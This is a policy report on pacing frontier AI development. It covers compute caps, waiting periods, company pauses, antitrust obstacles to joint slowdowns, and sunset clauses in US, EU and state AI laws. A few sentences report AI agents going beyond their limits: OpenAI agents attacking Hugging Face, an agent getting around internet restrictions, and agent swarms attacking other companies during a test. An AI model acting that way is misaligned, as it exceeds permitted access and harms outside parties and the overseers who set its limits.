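Suppose a cap on training lasts two years while a company keeps buying chips, so that its total compute doubles every year. When the cap ends, the company can put four times as much compute into a training run as it could when the cap began. At 3.25 months of progress per doubling, the extra compute is worth about 6.5 months, which could arrive in the time it takes to train one model. Better algorithms would add to the jump, because researchers can develop them in small experiments under the cap and apply them at full scale afterwards.

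The cap would still have delayed the more capable model by up to two years. But nobody would have studied the intermediate models, and finding problems in those is one of the main reasons to go slowly. Safety researchers who had kept pace with gradual progress would suddenly have to handle a much stronger model.

No government has capped frontier training and then lifted the cap, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could produce "dry tinder", meaning unused compute that could cause very fast progress once the agreement collapses. The group therefore proposed a deterrent for such agreements that it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". It worries less about domestic limits, which it expects to provide a year or so of extra time at most.

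Some indirect evidence supports the concern. In under three years, American companies raised the share of their compute used for reinforcement learning from a twentieth to more than half, so they can redirect existing chips on a large scale. A rule that forces companies to use most of their compute to serve customers would also keep revenue coming in to pay for more chips. However, a company might buy fewer chips if it expected a cap to last.

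The evidence that scarcity makes researchers more inventive is weaker. Chinese companies have had to economise on chips for years, and AI Under Heaven credits them with leading the world in efficiency research. ChinaTalk replies that these advances also help American companies, and that American innovations far outnumber them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* found no strong evidence in 2025 that Chinese models used compute more efficiently. A cap would probably let ideas accumulate, but there is little reason to expect it to make companies discover them faster.

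A waiting period creates a smaller overhang than a compute cap because it doesn't limit training. The company builds each model at full size, and the rule keeps only the newest ones out of use. With a three-month wait, and with AI accounting for 40% of progress, the newest model would be ahead of the newest permitted one by about 2.5 months of progress at today's pace. If the law lapsed, the company could use that extra capability at once. The jump would be the same size however many years the law had been in force, whereas the backlog under a compute cap grows for as long as the cap lasts.

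But the size of the backlog depends on the length of the wait. Under the nine-month age limit that the AI Futures Project suggests, the same calculation gives a backlog of about 6.5 months, the same as under the two-year cap. A backlog of finished models is still less dangerous than a backlog of chips, because evaluators can test the models while they wait. A legislature could reduce the jump after a compute cap by raising the cap in steps.

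### What companies do without a common rule

Companies can slow down on their own, and in 2026 they did so several times. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, says the company paused training meant for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra six days later. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).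 It later postponed pretraining from November to January, a longer delay.

These pauses refute the claim by Ma Jihua, an industry expert quoted in Global Times, that no company will slow down. But they were short and mostly covered only part of a company's work. Several also followed an embarrassing failure, and a company that has just lost control of its agents has reasons to pause other than pacing the industry.

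Anthropic's written policy is better evidence of how competition affects a longer commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under that rule, a company in a close race would continue development even though that is when a pause is most likely to be needed.

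Senior employees of several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in their July statement, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The companies could solve this by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law makes that risky.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

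Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as an output restriction, and that a safety justification would then probably fail. An agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule would carry much less legal risk.

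The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by pointing to risks that fall on everyone, but their argument would still be similar.

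On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google, as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. Public praise for an essay may not amount to an agreement, so the case could fail on that point alone. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

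European law raises a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit or control technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The competition lawyer Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they don't stop new companies from entering the market or growing. A joint limit on the speed of development would be harder to defend, since it restricts technical development by design.

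### What the existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires American courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and limits damages for ventures that notify the government. It generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research on their own, as a pacing agreement would. Holland & Knight describes the Act's protection as partial.

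In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that they can usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the same approach could cover a newly found weakness in a model or a report of misuse, but doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they asked for comments on a replacement this year but had not issued one by the summer.

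A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said in September that officials were considering whether to update the 2014 statement, and that any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one. None had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Guidance would help less than an exemption because it does not bind judges or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

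Most of the experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption from Congress but welcomed guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company needn't wait for an exemption to start improving safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Companies can share test methods without an exemption, but it is much less clear that they could agree to a joint slowdown without one.

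A limit set by statute largely avoids the problem. Section 1 applies to agreements, and a company that waits 90 days because the law requires it hasn't agreed to anything with its competitors. Companies may also lobby for such a law together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint requests to government. Even the plaintiffs in California don't object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But the statute or an agency would have to set the limit. A law that required developers to settle the pace among themselves would need an explicit antitrust exemption.

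### Whether incumbents gain

Even with a statute, the suspicion would remain that the leading companies want regulation to keep competitors out. On 15 September 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He accused them of asking for barriers to entry that would protect their position, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, likewise objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

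The charge that regulation favors incumbents is convincing for rules that require expensive staff and paperwork. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the voluntary accord six large companies signed with Trump in September calls for internal controls they already have. If Congress turned the accord into law, smaller competitors would have to build those controls from nothing.

A wait that applies only to models that advance the state of the art holds back the leader while companies further behind, including smaller American developers and Chinese ones, are free to catch up. The advantage reverses once a smaller company reaches the frontier. If a 90-day wait also delays release, a large company can earn money from its older models in the meantime, while a start-up with one promising model may have little else to sell. Limits set as a share of compute favour large companies more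 consistently. If every company may spend 5% of its compute on new capability, one with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much of that research.

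## How sunset clauses are written, and their use in AI bills

A sunset clause forces a legislature to reconsider a limit on AI, which may turn out to protect the leading companies or slow AI development in the wrong country. The clause can be a single sentence, but writing it involves several choices, and the AI bills of 2025 and 2026 differ widely on them.

### What a clause has to settle

A sunset clause can end a whole act, one government power, an exemption or a bar on state law. If the whole act ends, its duties on developers end too. If only an emergency power ends, the duties remain but officials can no longer act quickly. If an exemption ends, the company must follow the ordinary rules again.

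A sunset clause can cause problems when another provision depends on the one that expires. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for advanced AI, and would forbid developers to deploy such systems unless they take part. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the programme ended but the ban did not, developers would have to take part in tests that no longer existed. A sunset clause should therefore name every provision that expires with the main one.

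A sunset clause can end a rule on a calendar date or after a specified event. For example, a waiting period for new models could end once an agency certifies that testers no longer need it. Using an event fits the rule's purpose better, but companies and officials can argue about whether the event has happened.

Most of the AI bills count a fixed number of years from enactment, so the term starts before the duties do. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, has a three-year limit. Cato reports that the outside audits in the draft would begin a year after enactment, which would leave only two years of audits before the limit. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the largest developers up to a year to hire a licensed auditor, counted from the day the government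 licenses the first auditor with room for clients. The licensing rules are due six months after enactment. If the first licence followed three months later and Congress had added a three-year limit to the audit duty, audits might not start until month 21 of 36. Counting the three years from the day the duty takes effect would avoid losing that time.

The FRONTIER Act's delayed start resembles the sunrise clause proposed in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier's article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online digest. Under such a clause, a law takes effect only after the regulator has shown that it can enforce it.

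Frazier also distinguishes clauses that simply end a law from those that require an evaluation before a renewal vote. He thinks the simple kind often suits emergencies. For other laws, he wants criteria set in advance and suggests that university law centres could do the evaluation. The evaluation has to arrive early enough to influence the vote. Under the June draft's timetable of audits every six months, an evaluator reporting half a year before expiry would have at most four audits from each developer. Those audits might show whether auditors find problems that developers miss, but not whether audits prevent rare disasters.

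A clause can also set the majority needed for renewal. Such a requirement would be weak in Congress, because a later Congress can change it by ordinary law. The 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster already have a similar effect. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues, so even a united majority would need four more votes to renew an AI law.

Under section 109 of title 1 of the US Code, anyone who violates a temporary federal statute while it is in force remains liable after it expires, unless the statute provides otherwise. A developer that missed an audit could therefore still be fined after the law expired.

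The default preserves liability, but it doesn't mention licences or immunities. The June draft would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits over the models they audited. If the audit provisions lapsed, a victim might try to sue an auditor over work done two years earlier. A careful sunset clause would specify whether the protection continues for past audits and what happens to confidential documents the government has collected.

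A sunset clause on federal preemption needs its own transition rules. The ten-year moratorium that House Republicans proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws but not from passing them, so a state could have passed a law in the ninth year and enforced it the day after the moratorium ended. AI Central reports that the June 2026 draft would bar states from enacting certain laws as well as enforcing them, so a state without such a law would have to start the legislative process after the bar expired. The clause should also settle whether a state may punish a company after expiry for what it did while the bar was in force.

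### Why one chamber cannot renew a law

The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) prevents Congress from taking the simpler route of letting a committee extend an AI law each year or letting the Senate end it early. The immigration service had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. An immigration statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such a decision, and in 1975 the House did so by passing a resolution, without the involvement of the Senate or the president.

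The Court held that the House had exercised legislative power, because its resolution changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress. The Constitution allows this only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president, who may sign or veto it. Both chambers' earlier approval of the immigration statute containing the shortcut did not satisfy that requirement.

Renewing an expiring AI law would also change legal rights, since developers would otherwise be free of their duties after the end date. The House, the Senate and the president must therefore all take part, unless Congress overrides a veto. Any of the three can end the law by refusing to renew it. If the law had no end date, a president who disliked it would need Congress to repeal it.

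Congress can let an official extend a measure if the official makes a finding that the statute requires. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce renew certain emergency orders this way. The Secretary would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days, but the committees could not cancel it.

A sunset clause that ignored *Chadha* could leave a law permanent when it was meant to expire. The Court struck down only the one-chamber veto and left the rest of the immigration provision standing. If a court struck down a one-chamber renewal procedure in an AI law, it would have to decide whether the law still ended on the original date or now had no end date.

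European law permits much of what *Chadha* forbids. Under Article 97 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may amend certain parts of the Act, including the compute threshold for the most capable models, for five years from August 2024. This power then renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects, whereas a power under an American sunset clause would expire if legislators did nothing. Either the Parliament or the Council can also block an individual amendment on its own.

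### Reviews and updates without an end date

The EU AI Act requires periodic reviews instead of setting an end date. The Commission must check the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year, and report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Even if the Commission concluded that the Act worked badly, changing it would still require Parliament and the Council to act. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary for AI Security, a Commerce Department official, review the rules for developers' safety frameworks every year and the bill's size thresholds every two years.

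The effect of a review depends heavily on who carries it out. Frazier reports that nine American agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies, completed by 2014, found that agencies had revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of them. That figure includes clarifications, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten rules had failed. The difference between the two findings suggests that a legal duty to review achieves little if the officials responsible aren't interested.

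An agency with the power to update definitions can act without a new vote in Congress. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) says the June draft would let the Secretary of Commerce update key definitions by regulation. This suits numbers that become outdated quickly, such as a compute threshold, provided the agency can both raise and lower them.

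The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If better algorithms allowed a dangerous model to be trained with less, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the Act, however clear the review's findings were. Only Congress could lower the threshold, and the bill sets no date by which Congress must reconsider it.

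### What happens if nobody acts

The easiest way to compare these texts is to ask what would happen if every legislator and official ignored the deadline.

| Text | What has an end date | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Preemption and, according to Cato, most of the frontier AI regime: three years | States may regulate AI development again; the federal regime ends |
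| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Emergency orders: up to 45 or 90 days | The order lapses; the Act and its preemption continue |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Federal testing programme: seven years | Testing under the programme ends |
| SANDBOX Act, 2025 | Each company's exemption: two years | The ordinary federal rule applies again |
| Utah's AI Policy Act, 2024 | The Act: July 2027, after one extension | The state repeals its AI office and programme |
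| State AI moratorium, 2025 proposal | The bar on enforcing state laws: ten years | States may enforce their laws again |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The Commission's power to amend parts of the Act: five years | The power renews itself; the Act continues |

The sources differ on what the June draft's three-year sunset covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions it only for preemption. Cato says it also covers the transparency duties, the audits, access to AI models for maintainers of open-source software, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre. Trahan's summary lists proposed CAISI funding for 2027 to 2029, but that period is not by itself a sunset, because Congress can keep funding an agency after its original authorisation expires.

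If Cato is right, a lapse would roughly restore the position before the law, with states free to regulate and no federal duties. If only preemption expired, developers could face both federal and state duties. The most dangerous outcome would be for the federal duties to expire while preemption continued, because neither level of government would then regulate frontier development. A drafter can prevent this by giving both the same end date or by ending preemption first.

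The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, drops the three-year limit in the June draft. Neither the Act nor its preemption clause has an end date, so the bar on state rules would stay in place indefinitely if Congress did nothing. According to Keith, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was criticising a limit in the FRONTIER Act when he called three years "a lifetime in AI", but his complaint fits the June draft instead.

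Trahan's planned revision would partly solve this without an end date. It would leave stricter state laws in force, so states could respond to a new risk without waiting for Congress. By 29 November, her office had published a summary of the change but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The July text does set short time limits on emergency orders, which suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only after a new finding based on current facts.

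A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40. The Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional order is still in effect, which leaves five days to do so. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another unless the facts have materially changed. This protects developers from repeated temporary bans, but a missed deadline could also put a dangerous model back into use.

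The FRONTIER Act treats licences more loosely, setting no fixed term for an auditor's licence, though the Under Secretary must revoke it if new technology makes the auditor's methods obsolete. Large developers would have to renew a disclosure statement every year, and could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current one. The statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, and the Under Secretary doesn't approve the model, so the yearly renewal is closer to registration than to a safety inspection.

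When a sunset clause applies to an exemption rather than a rule, the company has to act to keep the exemption. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let an AI company apply for a two-year waiver of a federal regulation and renew it for up to ten years in total. If the company missed a renewal, the regulation would apply again. The short term gives officials regular chances to review the evidence, but a company that had built its product around a waiver for eight years would have a strong argument for keeping it.

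Utah has already extended the sunset date of an AI law. Its AI Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and created an office that can give companies temporary relief from state rules while they test products. The Act was due to expire a year later, but in 2025 the legislature moved the date to July 2027. One year was probably too short to learn much from the experiment, so the extension is little evidence of whether the programme works.

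The 2025 moratorium had the longest term and the weakest default. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, with no federal rules to take their place. Obernolte told the House committee that "no one wants this to go on for ten years" (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). He expected Congress to pass its own law sooner, but the text would have continued to block the states if Congress had not. Cruz cited the 1998 internet tax moratorium as a successful ten-year precedent, though Congress first set that one at three years. In late June 2025, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed to shorten the AI moratorium to five years. Blackburn withdrew, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

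Any federal bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan divided most of the June draft into 11 bills that cleared a House committee over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, where Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

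### Three years at the current pace

Epoch AI estimates that scores on its capabilities index rise by 14 to 15 points a year, or 42 to 45 points over three years. GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-6 Astra about 166, so when a three-year law passed today expires, AI models could be as far ahead of today's as GPT-6 Astra is ahead of GPT-4. Anyone writing an AI law with GPT-4 in mind would have had little reason to include rules for swarms of agents that attack other companies during a test.

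By the same arithmetic, the index would rise only about 3.5 points during a 90-day emergency order, 28 points between the FRONTIER Act's two-yearly threshold reviews, and about 100 points over the seven years of the Hawley–Blumenthal programme. Nobody can say with confidence what another 100 points would mean, or whether the index would still be useful by then.

Some parts of a law go out of date faster than others. A duty to report serious incidents could be just as useful for a much more capable model, while a compute threshold may need changing within months. An end date early enough for the threshold would be too early for the agency that collects the reports. It makes more sense to let the agency adjust the threshold often and have Congress vote on renewing the whole law less often.

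### Laws that changed without a sunset

Legislatures can also change a law that has no end date. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, with duties to manage risks and prevent algorithmic discrimination. The duties were to begin in February 2026, but the legislature postponed them to the end of June. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new start date, the governor signed a replacement that focuses on disclosure and a right to human review of important decisions. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

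Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over Colorado's original law, but no court had ruled when the state replaced it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado therefore gave up much of the original law before anyone could observe its effects. A sunset clause with an evaluation would have produced some evidence first, but only if the legislature had let the law take effect.

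The EU also acted shortly before a deadline. Its AI Act would have imposed duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and on AI in regulated products a year later. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment delayed the duties but did not give the Act an end date.

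In both cases, companies wanted relief from duties that would cost them money. These cases are weaker evidence that legislatures will repeal a rule companies like, such as a bar on state regulation. The people who would benefit from ending such a rule outnumber the companies but have fewer lobbyists.

### The case for and against an end date

Frazier's main argument for sunset clauses is that old rules stay in force long after their purpose has gone. American regulations still require truck drivers to place warning triangles on the road behind a stopped truck. A driverless truck would need to carry someone just to put out the triangles, and regulators have not yet approved warning lights as a substitute. If the rule had an end date, people who wanted to keep it would have to defend it.

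An end date also keeps the legislature involved. Trahan's office says the three-year limit on preemption is meant to force Congress to keep up with new technology and court decisions. A temporary rule can attract votes that a permanent one would not, because opponents know they will get another chance. Frazier warns that sponsors can abuse this by promising a serious review that never takes place.

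Many opponents of preemption remained opposed despite the three-year limit. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze in the June draft. They expected technology companies to use the provision to get other state laws struck down in court. Such a ruling could do lasting damage to a state's programme, even if the provision expired soon afterwards.

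Cato has the opposite complaint, that three years is too short. It worries that Congress would set up a complex system of audits and reports and then let it lapse almost at once. The June draft depends on private auditing firms, most of which would have to hire specialists and build secure facilities. The first audits would be due after a year, so these firms could count on only two years of compulsory business. Some would decide the investment was too risky, which would leave fewer auditors and make the law look worse when Congress reviewed it.

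Developers face similar uncertainty. They may put off spending on compliance if they expect a duty to expire, and even those relying on preemption may have to prepare for state rules. The trade group CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly companies adopt AI. Even if the estimate is right, a three-year bar would deliver only part of the savings.

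Each renewal also gives lobbyists another opportunity. Companies that dislike a safety duty don't need to win a vote to repeal it. They only need to delay the renewal until the date passes, or to demand concessions in return for letting it through. Consumer groups can use the same tactic against preemption. (How often such deadlines have led to lapses or automatic renewals in other fields is a question for the historical record.)

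Whether an end date is worthwhile comes down to comparing the expected cost of keeping a bad rule with the expected cost of losing a good one. A sunset clause is worth having if:

*p* × (*k* − *m*) × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *n* × *G* + *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the rule does more harm than good by the end date, and *B* is the net harm from keeping such a rule. The chance that the legislature fails to repeal a bad rule with no sunset is *k*, and the chance that it renews a bad rule with one is *m*. The chance that it fails to renew a good rule is *n*, *G* is the benefit lost when that rule expires, and *C* is the cost of the uncertainty and lobbying that a sunset creates. The formula leaves out the chance that a legislature repeals a good rule that has no end date.

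Suppose *k* is 80%, *m* is 30%, *n* is 20% and *C* is zero. If keeping a bad rule does as much harm as losing a good one, a sunset is worthwhile once the chance that the rule turns out badly exceeds 29%. If losing the good rule does six times as much harm, because it prevents serious accidents, that chance would have to exceed 71%, and few legislators would pass a rule they thought so likely to turn out badly.

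A better renewal procedure can matter more than the choice of date. If Congress guaranteed a timely vote and reduced the chance of an accidental lapse from 20% to 2%, the 71% would fall to 19%. A clause could also let the old rule continue for a few months if the chambers had begun but not finished their votes, as long as the original statute provided for that extension.

The value of *k* depends on who wants the rule changed. Colorado and the EU changed their laws quickly when companies objected to the cost, so a sunset adds little protection against safety duties that the industry dislikes. Companies would defend preemption or a waiver, so Congress would be more likely to leave a bad one in place. Congress can also restore preemption after an unwanted lapse, though the lapse would cause some confusion, while a dangerous model released during a lapse in safety rules may do permanent harm.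 End dates are therefore easier to justify for preemption and exemptions than for duties that restrict dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act does almost the reverse, letting emergency orders expire while preemption continues.

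## What happened to other laws with expiry dates

American legislatures have set end dates for agencies, surveillance powers, a gun law and security programmes. These cases give some evidence of how often legislatures keep good rules and drop bad ones when the date arrives. A few of the dates led to a careful review. Others led to renewals that changed little, or to the expiry of laws most legislators wanted to keep.

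### Agencies with an end date

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, at the urging of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government. The law gave regulatory agencies end dates and made the legislature decide, after a review, whether to continue each one. Other states soon copied it. In *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990), the political scientist Richard Kearney counted 36 states that had adopted sunset laws by 1981, 12 of which had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews were expensive and took up a lot of legislators' time, the affected trades lobbied to keep their licensing boards, and few agencies closed.

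Texas adopted its sunset law in 1977 and still uses it. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains the procedure. An agency is typically set to expire after 12 years. Before then, it writes an evaluation of itself, and the commission's permanent staff collect confidential comments and assess the agency against criteria in the statute, starting with whether Texas still needs it. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds a hearing and votes on recommendations, which go into a bill. In the current cycle, the staff began work in September 2025, 16 months before the legislative session that will decide. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind down.

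The commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it transferred or consolidated. About 7% of reviews ended in outright abolition, or 16% including the transfers and consolidations. The share of agencies that closed is higher, because Texas has reviewed some agencies more than once. The reviews mostly change agencies that survive. The legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001, and in 2023 it passed all 15 sunset bills. The commission's *Implementation of 2023 Sunset Recommendations* (2025) describes how staff later checked whether agencies had made the 159 changes those bills required. The commission also claims to have returned $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985, though this is its own estimate.

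Abolition is often impossible. Of the 12 bodies under review in 2024–25, nine could not be abolished whatever the review found, according to the commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). When abolition is possible, the bill that prevents it becomes a bargaining tool. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to preserve the state medical board and four other agencies because he wanted to force a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people may use. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups use these bills to expand government, and wants to end their must-pass status.

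### Surveillance powers

Congress has used sunset clauses most persistently for surveillance. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, made it easier for the government to obtain business records, under Section 215, and to keep tapping a suspect who changes phones. Both powers had end dates, as did the power a 2004 law added to watch foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

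Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a separate power, lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time but does not approve each target. Section 702's predecessor, a 180-day law passed in August 2007, let the court reject the government's procedures only if they were clearly unreasonable. That law expired in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with Section 702, which gave the court a larger role.

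| Power | Deadline | What Congress did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act powers | End of 2005 | Renewed, eventually to the end of 2009 | The government had to give facts showing that the records were relevant; library, medical and similar records needed approval from a senior FBI official |
| | 2009 to 2011 | Extended four times | Only the date |
| | June 2015 | Renewed after a one-day lapse | An end to the bulk collection of phone records |
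| | December 2019 | Extended by three months | Only the date |
| | March 2020 | Let them expire | New investigations lost these powers |
| Section 702 | End of 2012 | Renewed for five years | Only the date |
| | End of 2017 | Renewed to the end of 2023 | New rules for searching the collected messages |
| | End of 2023 | Extended to April 2024 | Only the date |
| | April 2024 | Renewed for two years | Stricter approval of FBI searches, but more companies and drug trafficking covered |
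| | April 2026 | Extended twice, to 12 June | Only the date |
| | June 2026 | Let it expire | Collection continued under existing court orders |

Congress has generally amended Section 702 through renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). But about half the renewals and extensions in the table changed only the date. The largest cut to the Patriot Act powers followed Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, which revealed that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress had repeatedly extended that section before the leaks. The controversy then made renewal difficult, according to Liu's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021). The 2015 deadline gave critics leverage, but the information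 they used came from the leaks.

The same powers expired in March 2020 even though both chambers wanted to keep some version of them. The House had passed a renewal with reforms. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the Senate passed a 77-day extension instead, and the House left town without voting on it. JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* reported that the Senate voted 80–16 in May for an amended renewal to December 2023. President Trump threatened a veto, and the House never passed that version. The government could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before they expired.

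Section 702's 2024 renewal is better evidence that a deadline can improve a law. FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The renewal wrote the FBI's existing approval procedures into law, so it can't explain the whole drop, although the approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to adopt them. The counts may also be too low. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, according to press accounts summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The government missed a legal deadline of 13 September to publish that ruling or a summary, so the public debate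 over renewal continued without it.

In 2026, disputes over other matters helped stop the renewal of Section 702. *FISA* (Grayer, 2026) reports that House conservatives withheld their votes until the speaker attached an unrelated measure. The resulting bill would have renewed Section 702 until 2029, tightened oversight of FBI searches and barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the bill passed the House 235–191, but a motion to take it up failed 47–52 in the Senate. On 11 June the House rejected a final short extension 198–218 because Democrats distrusted the acting director of national intelligence. Section 702 expired the next day.

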